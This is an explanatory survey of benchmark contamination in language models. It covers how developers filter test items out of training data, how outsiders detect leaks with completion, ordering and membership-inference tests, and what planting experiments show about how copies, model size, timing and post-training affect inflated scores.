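The weighting in step 4 deals with the stock phrases that caused problems for earlier rules. A phrase that occurs in thousands of exercises adds little to the score, while an unusual combination of names and numbers adds a lot. Because the cut-off is high, the method looks for near-exact copies, and most of the removed matches scored at least 0.95. The team notes that it will not find paraphrased or translated items.

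The K2-Horizon team scanned its training data for all 208 benchmark entries in its registry but removed matches only for the 18 benchmarks on which it reports results. Some of these have several entries, so they account for 27 of the 208. Anyone who tests K2-Horizon on one of the other 181 would have to check for leaks first, which is possible for the parts of the data that the team has published.

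The highest contamination rate in any dataset was 0.026% of documents, in a collection of worked answers to questions and instructions. Of the 37 datasets with any match, 35 had a rate of 0.01% or lower. The team removed 88,625 documents from 30 datasets. Another 8,462 documents in two other datasets, including the one with the highest rate, were still awaiting removal when the team compiled its figures, so it is unclear whether every match was removed before training.

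Machine-written text was no less contaminated than web text. The second-highest rate, 0.017%, was in texts a language model had written from retrieved web pages. Either the pages contained the test items or the model reproduced them from its own training data.

### Few documents, many test items

A rate per document is almost useless for estimating f, the share of test items that have leaked, because training datasets contain millions or billions of documents and a benchmark has perhaps a thousand items. One part of the K2 Team's collection of worked answers has 32.2 million documents, and 0.026% of that is more than 8,000. If each of those contained a different test item, they would cover several benchmarks completely. A single web page that lists an entire benchmark with its answers leaks every item, even if it is one page among ten billion.

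The K2 Team's filter found 5,218 GSM8K matches in 966 documents, counting each pair of a document and a test item as one match. The average matching document therefore contained between five and six of the test set's 1,319 problems. If the same six problems recurred in nearly all of those documents, less than 0.5% of the benchmark had leaked, but all of it could have leaked if the matches were spread out. The team does not report how many different items matched, so f before the removal could have been almost anything.

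The same applies to MMLU and its harder successor MMLU-Pro, which account for 84.6% of the matches the team removed. MMLU alone had 117,227 matches, about eight for each of its roughly 14,000 test questions, so some questions must have appeared repeatedly, which makes memorization more likely. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the 2025 AIME problems had no matches. These benchmarks are newer and much smaller, which would reduce the number of copies, but the filter would also have missed any reworded versions.

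To judge a benchmark score, readers need to know what share of the benchmark's items matched and, ideally, how many copies there were of each. Singh and colleagues report that share, and their figures look very different from rates per document. For 8 of their 13 benchmarks, an average of more than half the items counted as contaminated in Llama 1's training data. Their thresholds were much lower than the K2 Team's, so the two sets of figures don't contradict each other.

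### What Anthropic discloses

When a model's training data is secret, readers depend on what the developer publishes, usually in a system card, a long document on the model's training, safety tests and scores. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports results on more than 30 capability benchmarks. Its description of the training data lists deduplication and classification among the filtering methods but gives no matching rule, threshold or contamination rate. The card has no separate section on contamination, though it mentions the problem for DeepSWE, a set of 113 programming tasks that its creators wrote from scratch to avoid contamination. Writing new tasks protects them only until copies spread, and the models' knowledge extends to June 2026.

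Anthropic had disclosed more about Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. According to *Benchmark Contamination*, an online summary of that model's card, Anthropic filtered the training data for test items and called some leakage inevitable. The filter also covered images, using perceptual hashes, which give similar pictures similar codes and so can match a resized picture that an ordinary hash would miss.

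A correction to an earlier card shows how much depends on the developer's own records. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 first stated that the only data used in training from ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of visual puzzles, was the public training set. Anthropic then corrected this to say that it had pooled the public training and test sets, reshuffled them and trained on the result. It also replaced a chart of scores on the public test set with scores on a semi-private set that it had not used for training. An n-gram filter would not have helped, because the puzzles were in the training data by design, and readers of the first version could not tell that test puzzles were among them.

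## Checking for leakage from outside, from 2023: memory tests and newly written questions

Outsiders can test a model for leakage themselves instead of relying only on what its developer discloses. Memory tests look for signs that the model has seen a benchmark. Some need only the model's answers, while others need the probability it assigns to each token of a text. These probabilities are easy to compute for models with public weights, but commercial services often withhold them. Newly written questions like those in the benchmark show whether the model scores as well on items it cannot have seen.

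### Asking a model to finish a test item

Golchin and Surdeanu (2023), in *Time Travel in LLMs*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the first part of a test item and asked for the rest. The prompt named the dataset and the part of it containing the item. One item from the WNLI dataset begins with a dog chasing a cat up a tree. GPT-4 completed it word for word with "The cat waited at the top." When the prompt left out the dataset's name, GPT-4 wrote a longer sentence with a similar meaning, so the name seems to have helped it recall the original.

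The test used ten items from each part of seven datasets, and counted a part as leaked if the model's completion matched the original exactly for one item or very closely for two. By this rule, GPT-4 had seen test items from a news-classification dataset, a summarization dataset and WNLI. The rule agreed with human experts in 92% to 100% of cases, but the experts were also judging from the completions, since they could not see OpenAI's training data. A better check was to train GPT-3.5 on items from three datasets, after which it reproduced at least one item from each exactly.

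Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, ran a larger completion test on mathematics benchmarks. They showed each model the first 60% of a problem and counted how often it produced the remaining 40% exactly:

| Benchmark | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 0% |
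| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 100 | 0% | 0% |

The Qwen model also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems after seeing only the first 60% of the text, compared with 2% on LiveMathBench. The two AIME rows are especially informative because they cover the same contest in consecutive years, and the 2025 contest took place after the model's release.

The comparisons with newer problems and a second model are necessary because the ends of mathematics problems are often predictable. When Wu and colleagues showed 80% of each problem instead of 60%, Llama completed 10% of the AIME 2025 problems, which it could not have memorized.

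An exact completion of a long, distinctive text is strong evidence that the model trained on it. Failure to complete the text is only weak evidence that it didn't, because Carlini and colleagues had found that models rarely complete passages that appeared only a few times in their training data. Even a few copies may still raise a score.

A variant for multiple-choice tests hides one of the wrong options and asks the model to restore it. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) tried this on 513 MMLU questions with six models and concluded that 72.5% of the questions showed signs of memorization. That figure is probably much too high. It counts a question if the model restored half the words of the missing option, or if it filled in one missing word of the question, which a good reader can often do from context. The models restored the missing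 option exactly in only 14.2% of cases. DeepSeek-R1 never did so, and it answered 29% of a separate set of MMLU questions correctly, barely better than guessing. This suggests a fault in how the experiment processed its answers.

### Comparing the published order with shuffled orders

Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, developed a contamination test with a known false-alarm rate. The order of items in a benchmark file usually doesn't matter, so there is no reason for a model to assign the published order a higher probability than any other unless it trained on the file and learned which item follows which.

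The simplest version computes the probability of the file in its published order and in 99 shuffled orders. If the published order comes out on top, the chance of that happening without a leak is 1 in 100. Stronger evidence would take far more shuffles, so Oren and colleagues divide the file into blocks of consecutive items and shuffle only within each block. For block i they compute

s_i = log p(published order) − average of log p(shuffled orders).

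Without a leak, the s_i average about zero. A t-test combines the blocks into one result by checking whether this average differs from zero by more than chance would explain.

To see how sensitive the test was, they trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens that included ten small benchmarks. The test detected all seven benchmarks that appeared at least ten times, each with a false-alarm probability below one in ten billion. It missed all three that appeared once. In a further experiment, detection became reliable at around four copies.

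The guarantee against false alarms holds only if the published order is arbitrary. The test flagged 14 of MMLU's 57 files for two models that could not have trained on them. One was GPT-2, which is older than MMLU, and the other was trained only on medical papers. Oren and colleagues left those files out and advised benchmark creators to shuffle their items before publication and say that they did.

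This matters for the results in *MEGAVERSE* (2023), which applied the test to multilingual benchmarks and flagged every model except one version of Google's Gemma. One of the benchmarks was XQuAD, a reading test with several questions about each passage. If its file keeps those questions together, a model will assign a higher probability to the published order than to a shuffled one, even if it was never trained on the file.

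Oren and colleagues also tested four well-known open models on eight benchmarks and found little sign of leakage. The strongest sign was for Mistral-7B on a set of school science questions, with a p-value of 0.001, which is borderline given how many combinations they tried. But the test only detects a file that the model saw in order, so it misses items scattered over many web pages, which can also raise a score. It found no sign of leakage in Pythia-1.4B on any benchmark they tried. Singh and colleagues, who could search the training data, later estimated that leaked text had raised other Pythia models' scores on some benchmarks.

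### Membership inference from token probabilities

Membership inference tries to tell whether one particular text was in the training data. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, compared five methods, all based on the idea that a model predicts its training texts unusually well:

- The loss method uses the model's average prediction error on the text.
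- The reference method subtracts the error of a second model, to allow for texts that are easy for any model.
- The compression method divides the error by the size of the text after file compression, for the same reason.
- The neighbourhood method compares the error with the error on slightly altered versions of the text.
- Min-k% looks only at the least probable tokens, on the theory that a text the model hasn't seen will contain a few big surprises.

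They tested these methods on Pythia models, using texts from The Pile that were in the training data and others that its creators had held back. The usual measure is AUC, the probability that a method ranks a random training text above a random held-back one, so random guessing scores 0.5. With the largest model (12 billion parameters), the best method reached 0.56 on The Pile as a whole. Only computer code gave results above 0.6.

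One reason is that large models usually see each training text about once, which leaves only a faint trace. Another is that unseen texts overlap with training texts. In the average held-back Wikipedia article, 32.5% of the seven-word runs also appeared in the training data. According to Duan and colleagues, some earlier studies had reported success because they compared older training texts with newer unseen ones, so a method could do well by detecting differences in date and topic. Small edits were enough to make a training text look unseen, so these methods are likely to miss a reworded test item.

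Hayes and Shumailov (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, used a method that needs much more computation because it trains many reference models for comparison. It worked better than guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings.

Weak evidence from each item can still add up across a benchmark. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, found that membership inference works on language models when it pools many documents. For example, suppose a method has an AUC of only 0.55 per item, and its scores follow a bell curve with the same spread for leaked and clean items. The average score over 1,000 leaked items would then differ from the average over 1,000 clean ones by about four standard errors, which is very unlikely to be chance. But it is hard to find 1,000 clean items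 that are otherwise just like the suspect ones.

Even a clear signal may not count as proof. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) argues that an accuser must show how rarely the method would accuse an innocent developer. That requires knowing how the same model would have behaved without the text, and outsiders can't retrain it. The paper makes an exception for text that its author picked at random from a set of alternatives before publication. If a benchmark's author writes 100 equally plausible versions of an identifying sentence and publishes one, a model that never saw it has only a 1% chance of assigning that version the highest probability. The same logic applies to Oren's test if the benchmark's creators shuffled the items. The paper also accepts it as sound evidence if someone can get the model to reproduce the text.

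### CoDeC and the effect of examples

Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, proposed a method called CoDeC, for Contamination Detection via Context. Putting an example from an unfamiliar benchmark in the prompt usually helps a model predict the next item, because the example shows the format and style. If the model already knows the benchmark well, the example adds little and can disrupt what it has memorized. CoDeC measures this in three steps:

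1. It computes the average log-probability of each item's tokens.
2. It puts another item from the same benchmark in front and computes the average again.
3. It reports the percentage of items for which the extra example lowered the probability.

Zawalski and colleagues tested CoDeC on 13 models with published training data. It separated datasets used in training from unseen ones almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.999, compared with 0.785 for Min-k% and 0.757 for the loss method. The researchers treat a CoDeC score above 80% as a warning sign, and about 100 items are enough for a stable score. Most unseen datasets scored below 20%, but a few came close to 60%, so the researchers recommend comparing several models on the same benchmark.

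The near-perfect figure may overstate how well the method works, because the two groups of datasets differed in more than whether the model had seen them. The training datasets included collections such as scientific papers, while the unseen ones included recent benchmarks and news. In a second experiment that avoids this problem, the team trained models further on a chosen dataset, and the CoDeC score rose above 90% every time.

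But CoDeC seems to measure familiarity with a kind of text more than memory of particular items. In one model, the CoDeC scores of the training datasets rose sharply within the first 2% of training, before the model had seen most of the texts in them. Training on some MMLU questions also raised the CoDeC score for MMLU questions the model hadn't seen. Zawalski and colleagues accept that a high score does not prove that a benchmark was in the training data, since practice on similar questions could have the same effect. A high score is still useful to someone comparing models, because heavy practice on one type of question can also inflate benchmark results.

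They then tested more than 40 recent models on widely used benchmarks. Most scored well below the warning level, though a few scored unusually high on particular benchmarks. The largest models generally had very low scores.

### Why detection is fragile for reasoning models

Most leading models are now reasoning models, which write out a long series of steps before answering. Developers train them partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. This makes leaks harder to detect, because a tester usually has only the question and the answer, while the model may have trained on worked solutions that the developer never published.

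In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) leaked half the items of six mathematics and science benchmarks to several models and tested ten detection methods. In one model, the leak raised the average score by 8.8 points. At first, some methods could distinguish the leaked items from the rest. The best had an AUC of 0.89, but it assumed knowledge of the training data that outsiders rarely have. After further training, several simpler methods fell to near chance, while about seven points of the inflation remained.

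Wang and colleagues also leaked benchmark questions to models that were already good at reasoning. One model's average score rose from 48% to 60%, yet almost every detection method did little better than guessing. Most of the methods look for a difference between the leaked and unseen halves of each benchmark, but the models had become more confident on both. CoDeC, which was not among the ten methods tested, does not depend on such a difference, so it may work better.

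*Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) studies leaks during reinforcement learning. It argues that detection methods based on token probabilities fail at this stage because the training rewards correct answers instead of teaching the model to reproduce a text. It proposes another method and a set of mathematics and logic tasks for testing it. For now, a reasoning model may have trained on a benchmark even if a memory test finds no sign of it.

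Chai and colleagues try to correct the score without identifying the leaked items. They train a small network to slightly change the numbers that represent each question inside the suspect model, so that the model's output resembles that of an earlier version with less exposure to the benchmark. They report that this removes much of the inflation with little loss on clean questions. The method requires access to the weights and to an earlier version, so it mainly suits open models that someone has trained further. It could also hide some real improvement, since it pulls the model back toward its earlier behaviour.

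### New questions in the style of GSM8K

A direct way to estimate score inflation is to write a new test that is as similar as possible to the old one. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They hired people to write word problems without help from language models. The writers saw three GSM8K problems as examples and had to write a new one that took a given number of steps. A second group solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any problem where the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed all the checks. The team then selected 1,205 whose answers were about as large as those in GSM8K, because models find big numbers harder. They called the result GSM1k and kept it unpublished.

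A lower score on GSM1k would mean little if the new problems were harder, so the team compared the difficulty of the two sets in three ways:

- People who saw four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, and guessing would give 20%.
- In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems.
- GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data is older than GSM8K, did about equally well on both.

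The last check is weak because such old models solve few problems of either kind. Together, though, the checks suggest that GSM1k is no harder than GSM8K and may be slightly easier.

Some models did up to 8% worse on GSM1k. Nearly all versions of Microsoft's Phi and most of the Mistral models scored lower, while the leading models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, did about as well on both tests. Small drops in single models could be chance, since the difference between the two tests has a standard error of about 1.8 points for a model that scores around 70%. But sampling noise can't easily explain a drop in almost every member of a family.

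Leakage probably explains only part of the drops in score. If memorizing GSM8K had caused them, the models that dropped most should also assign its text the highest probability. Zhang and colleagues found only a modest link, with a rank correlation of 0.36. One of the models with the largest drops assigned the GSM8K text a rather low probability. The Llemma models assigned it a high probability, and their developers had reported a few GSM8K items in the training data, yet their scores hardly dropped. Developers may also have inflated scores without any leaked items, by training on similar problems or by repeatedly choosing the version of a model that did best on GSM8K.

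The drops also did not mean that the models were merely reciting answers. Phi-2 lost 6% but still solved over half of the new problems, about as many as a Llama model 25 times its size.

### Telling leakage from a harder test

GSM1k illustrates a general rule. A drop on a new test is evidence of inflation only to the extent that it exceeds the drop for a clean model:

excess drop = (old score − new score, suspect model) − (old score − new score, clean model).

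Suppose a suspect model falls from 80% to 72% and a clean one from 60% to 57%. A harder test probably accounts for three points of the suspect model's drop, which leaves five to explain. This assumes the extra difficulty affects both models equally, which is more plausible if they are about equally good.

Other rewritten tests are harder to interpret. According to Reddy M and Karmakar, models score lower on MMLU-CF, a rebuilt version of MMLU with strict measures against leakage, and their ranking changes. The lower scores could mean that the new questions are harder. The change in ranking is better evidence of leakage, because a uniformly harder test should leave the order mostly intact, but it could also occur if the new questions suit some models better.

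Reddy M and Karmakar also had GPT-4o reword 100 MMLU questions. The six models' average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 56.4%, and to 54.5% when the new wording described people and things indirectly instead of naming them. But indirect questions are harder for anyone, because the reader first has to work out what they refer to. GPT-4o itself did 8.9 points better on its own rewordings than on the originals, so the rewording may have favoured the model that wrote it.

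In *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, Song, Yan and colleagues (2026) had several copies of a model garble each of 100 questions, then gave the combined results to another copy to answer. When accuracy was higher than with a single faithful version of the question, they took this as a sign that fragments of the question had reactivated memories of the benchmark. A simpler explanation is that several rewritings give the final copy more hints than one does.

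A program can also generate new questions. Zhang and colleagues point out that changing the numbers in existing problems covers only a small part of what a benchmark is meant to test. But such questions can expose mistakes that a leaked benchmark causes in research. In 2025 several teams reported that Qwen2.5 models got better at mathematics through reinforcement learning even when the rewards were random. Wu and colleagues reproduced the gain on MATH-500, then repeated the training with newly generated arithmetic problems, where only correct rewards brought steady improvement. They concluded that random rewards had mainly helped the model retrieve memorized answers. But part of the gain on MATH-500 came from the model getting used to the prompt format, and long calculations are a different task from MATH-500's varied problems, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of leakage.

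### Contests newer than the model

The GSM1k results describe models from 2024, and grade-school problems no longer challenge the best systems. New contests are now a better test of whether leakage explains high scores in mathematics. The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six new problems every year, and recent AI systems score at the top on contests held after their training. They cannot have memorized those problems, so leakage can't explain their scores. The systems may well have practised on decades of older Olympiad problems, as human contestants do.

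New contests are less useful for comparing models of similar ability because they have few problems. On a 30-problem contest such as AIME, a score of 50% has a standard error of about nine percentage points. Developers and researchers therefore still compare models on large, older benchmarks, where leaks can distort the ranking.

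## Experiments that plant test items in training data

An experiment can separate the effect of a leak from other differences between test items, which overlap counts and memory tests can't fully do. Researchers pick test items at random, put them into the training data of a new model, and compare its score on those items with its score on similar items they held back. Because the leaked items are picked at random, any difference beyond sampling noise must come from the leak. In the notation used earlier, this measures p_m − p_g directly. To limit the cost, most of these experiments use models much smaller than the ones people use every day.

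### Number of copies and model size

Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, trained models with 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters from scratch. They pooled questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU and HellaSwag, removed near-duplicates and divided the rest into groups. They kept 10,000 questions out of the training data and inserted the other groups, with their correct answers, at random positions in up to 144 copies. The table gives the accuracy of models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. This ratio, called the Chinchilla ratio after a 2022 DeepMind model, produces roughly the best model for a fixed amount of computing power.

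| Parameters | Held-out items | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42% | 48% | 57% | 96% |
| 350 million | 45% | 56% | 70% | 96% |
| 774 million | 49% | 65% | 81% | 96% |
| 1.6 billion | 52% | 68% | 82% | 95% |

Four copies of the test questions added 6 points for the smallest model and almost 16 for the two largest. One copy of 10,000 questions comes to about half a million tokens, or 0.003% of the 774-million-parameter model's training data. Bordt and colleagues estimate that even a single copy could add up to 3 points under these conditions. They left single copies out of the main experiment because the differences in preliminary runs, often one or two points, were within the margin of error.

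Training on more text weakened the effect. With 12 copies, the smallest model gained 18 points when trained on twice the Chinchilla-recommended amount of text, but showed no measurable gain when trained on 15 times the recommended amount.

On a multiple-choice test, a leak only has to make the correct option more probable than a few others. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, studied tests where the model has to write out a solution. They added the whole MATH test set to the training data of models with 34 million to 344 million parameters. The set has 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. They trained a separate model for each number of copies, from none to 3,162. Up to about ten copies, scores stayed close to those of a model trained on none. At around 100 copies, they jumped almost to the maximum.

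A hundred copies of MATH is a very large leak for models of this size. The test set has about 1.4 million tokens, so 100 copies make up 2% of the largest model's training text and about 20% of the smallest model's. In Bordt's 774-million-parameter run, 12 copies added 32 points, and 12 copies of 10,000 questions would be only 0.04% of the training text.

The models had only memorized the solutions, since models this small can't do competition mathematics. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers, accuracy fell to practically zero, the same as for models that hadn't trained on the test problems. Later fine-tuning experiments showed that larger models can also gain from reworded items.

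Long solutions are harder to recite than short ones, especially if the model chooses its words with some randomness, which is controlled by a setting called temperature. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable next token, and higher values make less probable tokens more likely. Suppose the model has a 1% chance of straying from the memorized text at each token. It would then reproduce a 100-token solution intact 37% of the time and a 400-token solution only 2% of the time. For the largest model with 316 copies in its training data, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by almost 100% on solutions of 400 tokens.

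Schaeffer and colleagues also estimated how much computing power a leak is worth. They measured the loss on the reference solutions, which is the logarithm of perplexity, and fitted

L(C) = E + C₀ · C^(−α),

where C is the computing power used in training and C₀ and α describe how fast the loss falls. E is the irreducible error, the loss that would remain with unlimited computing power. For clean training data E was 3.594, which corresponds to a perplexity of 36. With 316 copies it was 0.0347, a perplexity of 1.04, so the model knew nearly every token in advance. Almost every model with even a single copy already had a loss below 3.594. According to the fit, no amount of additional computing power would bring a model trained on the clean data down to that level.

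This result depends on extrapolating from five small models to unlimited computing power. It also concerns loss, which can fall without the score rising. With one copy of the test items in their training data, the models predicted the solutions better but solved hardly any more problems.

### Forgetting and the timing of the leak

To find out why extra training text weakens the effect of leaked test items, Bordt and colleagues planted items in only one part of a training run. They trained a 124-million-parameter model on clean text up to the Chinchilla ratio, about 2.5 billion tokens. They added the test items to the next 2.5 billion tokens and then continued with new text. After another 2.5 billion tokens, the model's accuracy was still inflated on every group of planted items. After 12.5 billion, the model did no better on the planted items than on the held-out ones, even those planted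 144 times.

This happens only if the later text is new. When the team trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the effect of the leak levelled off above zero.

Forgetting also occurred in OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Bordt and colleagues took a partly trained version and added four copies of every question from four benchmarks to its training data. Accuracy rose by an average of 17 points. After they ran 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared. Scores on HellaSwag and PiQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, were still about 2 points too high.

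Part of the explanation is weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks all of a model's parameters slightly at every training step. If γ is the learning rate (the size of the steps) and λ the strength of the decay, the direct contribution of one step shrinks after T more steps to

(1 − γλ)^T.

With γ = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, for example, 74% is left after 10,000 steps and 5% after 100,000. In the small model, the effect of the leak faded faster than the formula predicts, so Bordt and colleagues used it as a cautious estimate for training runs too expensive to repeat. They concluded that OLMo-7B has probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data, and Llama 3 405B, Meta's largest model of 2024, the first 10%. This evidence is indirect and is of little use for judging leaks in the rest of the data.

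In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated the experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 210 billion tokens, seven times the Chinchilla ratio. When they spread the copies over the whole run, four copies added about one point and 144 added 19. They planted another set of items only in the second stretch of training, as in the original experiment. After five more stretches of the same length, the effect of 144 copies was still statistically significant, so a model may never completely forget items repeated that often.

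This last result is not very reliable, because the items with the fewest copies also showed a significant effect, while those with intermediate numbers did not. Bordt and Pawelczyk suspect that the groups of questions differed systematically from the start. If so, that could also explain part of the effect at 144 copies.

Schaeffer and colleagues found a similar dilution on MATH when they trained on up to 16 times the usual amount of text. The extra text lowered test loss for models with little or no leaked data and raised it for heavily contaminated ones. The number of leaked copies at which extra text began to hurt fell from 32 for the 34-million-parameter model to one for the 93-million-parameter model, so bigger models lost the advantage of a leak more readily.

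The largest experiment that planted test items during pretraining is on translation. In *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 325 billion tokens each. They first searched the data for translation test items and removed those already there, about 10%, from their tests. They then planted 1, 10 or 100 copies of the remaining items at different points in training. Planting sentences together with their translations raised BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a reference translation, by up to 30 points for the larger model and about 9 for the smaller one. To check whether the models had become better translators, the team also tested them on the following year's test set, which they had not planted. Average gains were up to 26 points larger on the planted set than on the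 unplanted one.

The timing of the leak strongly affected how much it inflated scores. In one test of the larger model with 100 copies, an early leak raised the score by about 70 points, but the gain shrank to about 40 after 100,000 more training steps. Leaks late in training caused smaller spikes but left more inflation at the end. Copies spread evenly over most of the run had the largest lasting effect. Bordt and colleagues found the same pattern with multiple-choice questions.

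Accidental leaks are probably closest to the evenly spread case, since developers usually shuffle their data and a popular test item appears on many pages, so some copies will come near the end of training. Deliberately repeating web pages, as in Olmo 3's training data, can also spread copies through training.

The effect also depends on what leaks. In the translation experiment, planting only the original sentences or only the translations had small and inconsistent effects. Even 100 complete copies had no effect on scores for three languages that were otherwise missing from the training data, including Wolof and Yoruba. The translations alone may matter more in other models. *When Flores Bloomz Wrong* (Tan, 2026) found that Bloomz, a multilingual model trained on the translation benchmark FLORES, had inflated scores even for pairs of languages it had not seen together, because it had memorized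 the reference translations.

### The contamination paradox

These results seem to contradict each other. Four copies of a question can add 16 points, and yet 144 copies can leave no trace. Schaeffer, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Contamination Paradox*, offer an explanation based on two quantities. One is the model's capacity to memorize, which grows with its number of parameters. The other is its incentive, meaning how much memorizing the test items would reduce its overall training loss. The incentive depends on the dose, which is the proportion of benchmark tokens in the training data:

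dose = (copies × tokens in the benchmark) / (tokens in the training data).

According to *The Contamination Paradox*, the effect of a leak depends on the dose and on model size. The dose rises with the number of copies and falls with the amount of training text, so the same leak can have a strong effect in one training run and a negligible effect in another.

The translation results fit this explanation. Both models were trained on the same text with the same amounts of planted test data, and the one with eight times as many parameters gained about 2.5 times as much in score on average.

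The same explanation can be applied to Llama 3 70B, which Meta trained on 15 trillion tokens, more than ten times what the Chinchilla ratio calls for at its size. One copy of Bordt's 10,000 questions would make up about 0.000003% of that text, a thousandth of their share in the 774-million-parameter model's training text. Llama's greater capacity should offset some of this difference. In the table above, four copies made up half as large a share of the training text for the 1.6-billion-parameter model as for the 774-million-parameter one, but the score gain stayed at almost 16 points.

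If this trade-off holds at every size, a 70-billion-parameter model trained at the Chinchilla ratio would also gain about 16 points from four copies. Llama 3 70B, which was trained on more than ten times as much text, would need over 40 copies for the same gain, and four copies would add one or two points. This is a rough extrapolation from models less than a fortieth of the size. It suggests that a few copies of a benchmark would raise such a model's score only slightly, but dozens could still clearly inflate it.

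The dose can't be the whole explanation, though. The model that Bordt and Pawelczyk trained was about as large as the 1.6-billion-parameter model in the table but was trained on 6.6 times as much text, so its 144 copies were the same dose as about 22 copies in the earlier model. Just 12 copies added 30 points to the earlier model's score. If only the dose mattered, the 144 copies should have added more than 30 points, but they added 19. The two experiments used different training data and question formats, which may account for some of the gap. But a smaller gain is also what one would expect if new text makes a model forget the leaked questions as well as diluting them.

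The formula also omits timing. In the translation experiment, the final inflation depended on whether the copies came early, late or throughout training, even though the number of copies, and so the dose, was the same. A leak near the end of pretraining may therefore have a large effect despite a tiny overall dose, because little new text follows it.

### Leaks and post-training

Post-training datasets are much smaller than pretraining datasets, so a few copies of a benchmark can make up a large share of them. Wang and colleagues trained one version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 15,000 clean examples and another on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of six complete benchmarks, which made up 27% of its data. The copies raised the average score from 42.5% to 53.3%, even though the model has 7 billion parameters and had been pretrained on trillions of tokens. On Minerva Math, a set of university-level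 science and mathematics problems, the version trained on the copies scored 44.5%, compared with 37.5% for a version trained on 1.2 million clean examples.

Post-training can also restore the score advantage from leaked test items after it seems to have faded. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, continued pretraining four models, with 0.5 billion to 4 billion parameters, on 25 billion tokens. They planted five copies of GSM8K and of MBPP, a set of short Python problems, in the first 2 billion tokens. Scores spiked, then fell to about the same level as those of models trained without the leak. The researchers then gave both groups the same clean post-training, either fine-tuning on worked examples or reinforcement learning. Afterward, the contaminated models scored 2 to 4 points higher in almost every case.

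Most of these gaps could individually be due to chance. On GSM8K's 1,319 problems, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between two models is about ±3.5 points. Nearly all the gaps point in the same direction, which is better evidence than any single gap, though the researchers trained each model only once.

After fine-tuning, the contaminated models were ahead only on the leaked benchmarks. After reinforcement learning, they also had a smaller lead on two benchmarks that Kocyigit and Yildirim had not planted, HumanEval and GSM-Plus, so part of that gain may be real skill. GSM-Plus is weak evidence of this because its problems are altered versions of the leaked GSM8K problems.

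Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned their models on the MATH benchmark's separate training problems and measured the loss on its test set. Fine-tuning lowered the test loss when pretraining had included fewer than ten copies of the test set, made no difference at ten copies, and raised the loss above ten. On test problems with altered numbers, fine-tuning still helped in 14 of 17 cases. The models were apparently learning some mathematics while forgetting the solutions they had memorized, and in heavily contaminated models the forgetting outweighed the learning. If a benchmark score drops after fine-tuning, the earlier score may therefore have been inflated.

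The two studies are compatible. Kocyigit and Yildirim planted five copies, fewer than the number at which fine-tuning began to do harm. They also compared contaminated models with clean ones rather than with the same models' earlier scores.

In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) tested leaks in post-training with tasks that no model could have already seen. Each task is a database query or a short Python program with one missing value and four options. A made-up registry determines the correct option, and nothing in the task reveals it, so a model without the leaked answer can only guess. Singh fine-tuned Mistral 7B and the 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 using adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters. For each model and type of task, Singh trained one adapter on the answers to half of the tasks and a second on the answers to the other half. Each record containing a leaked answer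 appeared 32 times in the training data.

This design tests each task with and without the leak, so differences in difficulty between tasks can't affect the result. Across 2,048 tasks, accuracy was about 25% without the leak, as expected from guessing, and between 28% and 36% with it, a gain of 3.2 to 10.7 points. The gains were almost as large when Singh reworded the tasks, and ranged from 2.8 to 5.6 points when Singh also changed the names of tables and data fields.

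The gains may have survived rewording because every version of a task kept the same unique key. A model that had memorized which value belonged to which key could ignore the rest of the text. The MATH problems had no such key, and rewording them removed the entire gain. The size of the effect in *LeakScale* also depends on choices such as the temperature and the strength of the adapters, and Singh trained each adapter only once. The experiment is good evidence that leaks in post-training raise scores, but readers can't use its range of 3 to 11 points to correct scores on other benchmarks.

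## Reworded and equivalent test items that filters miss

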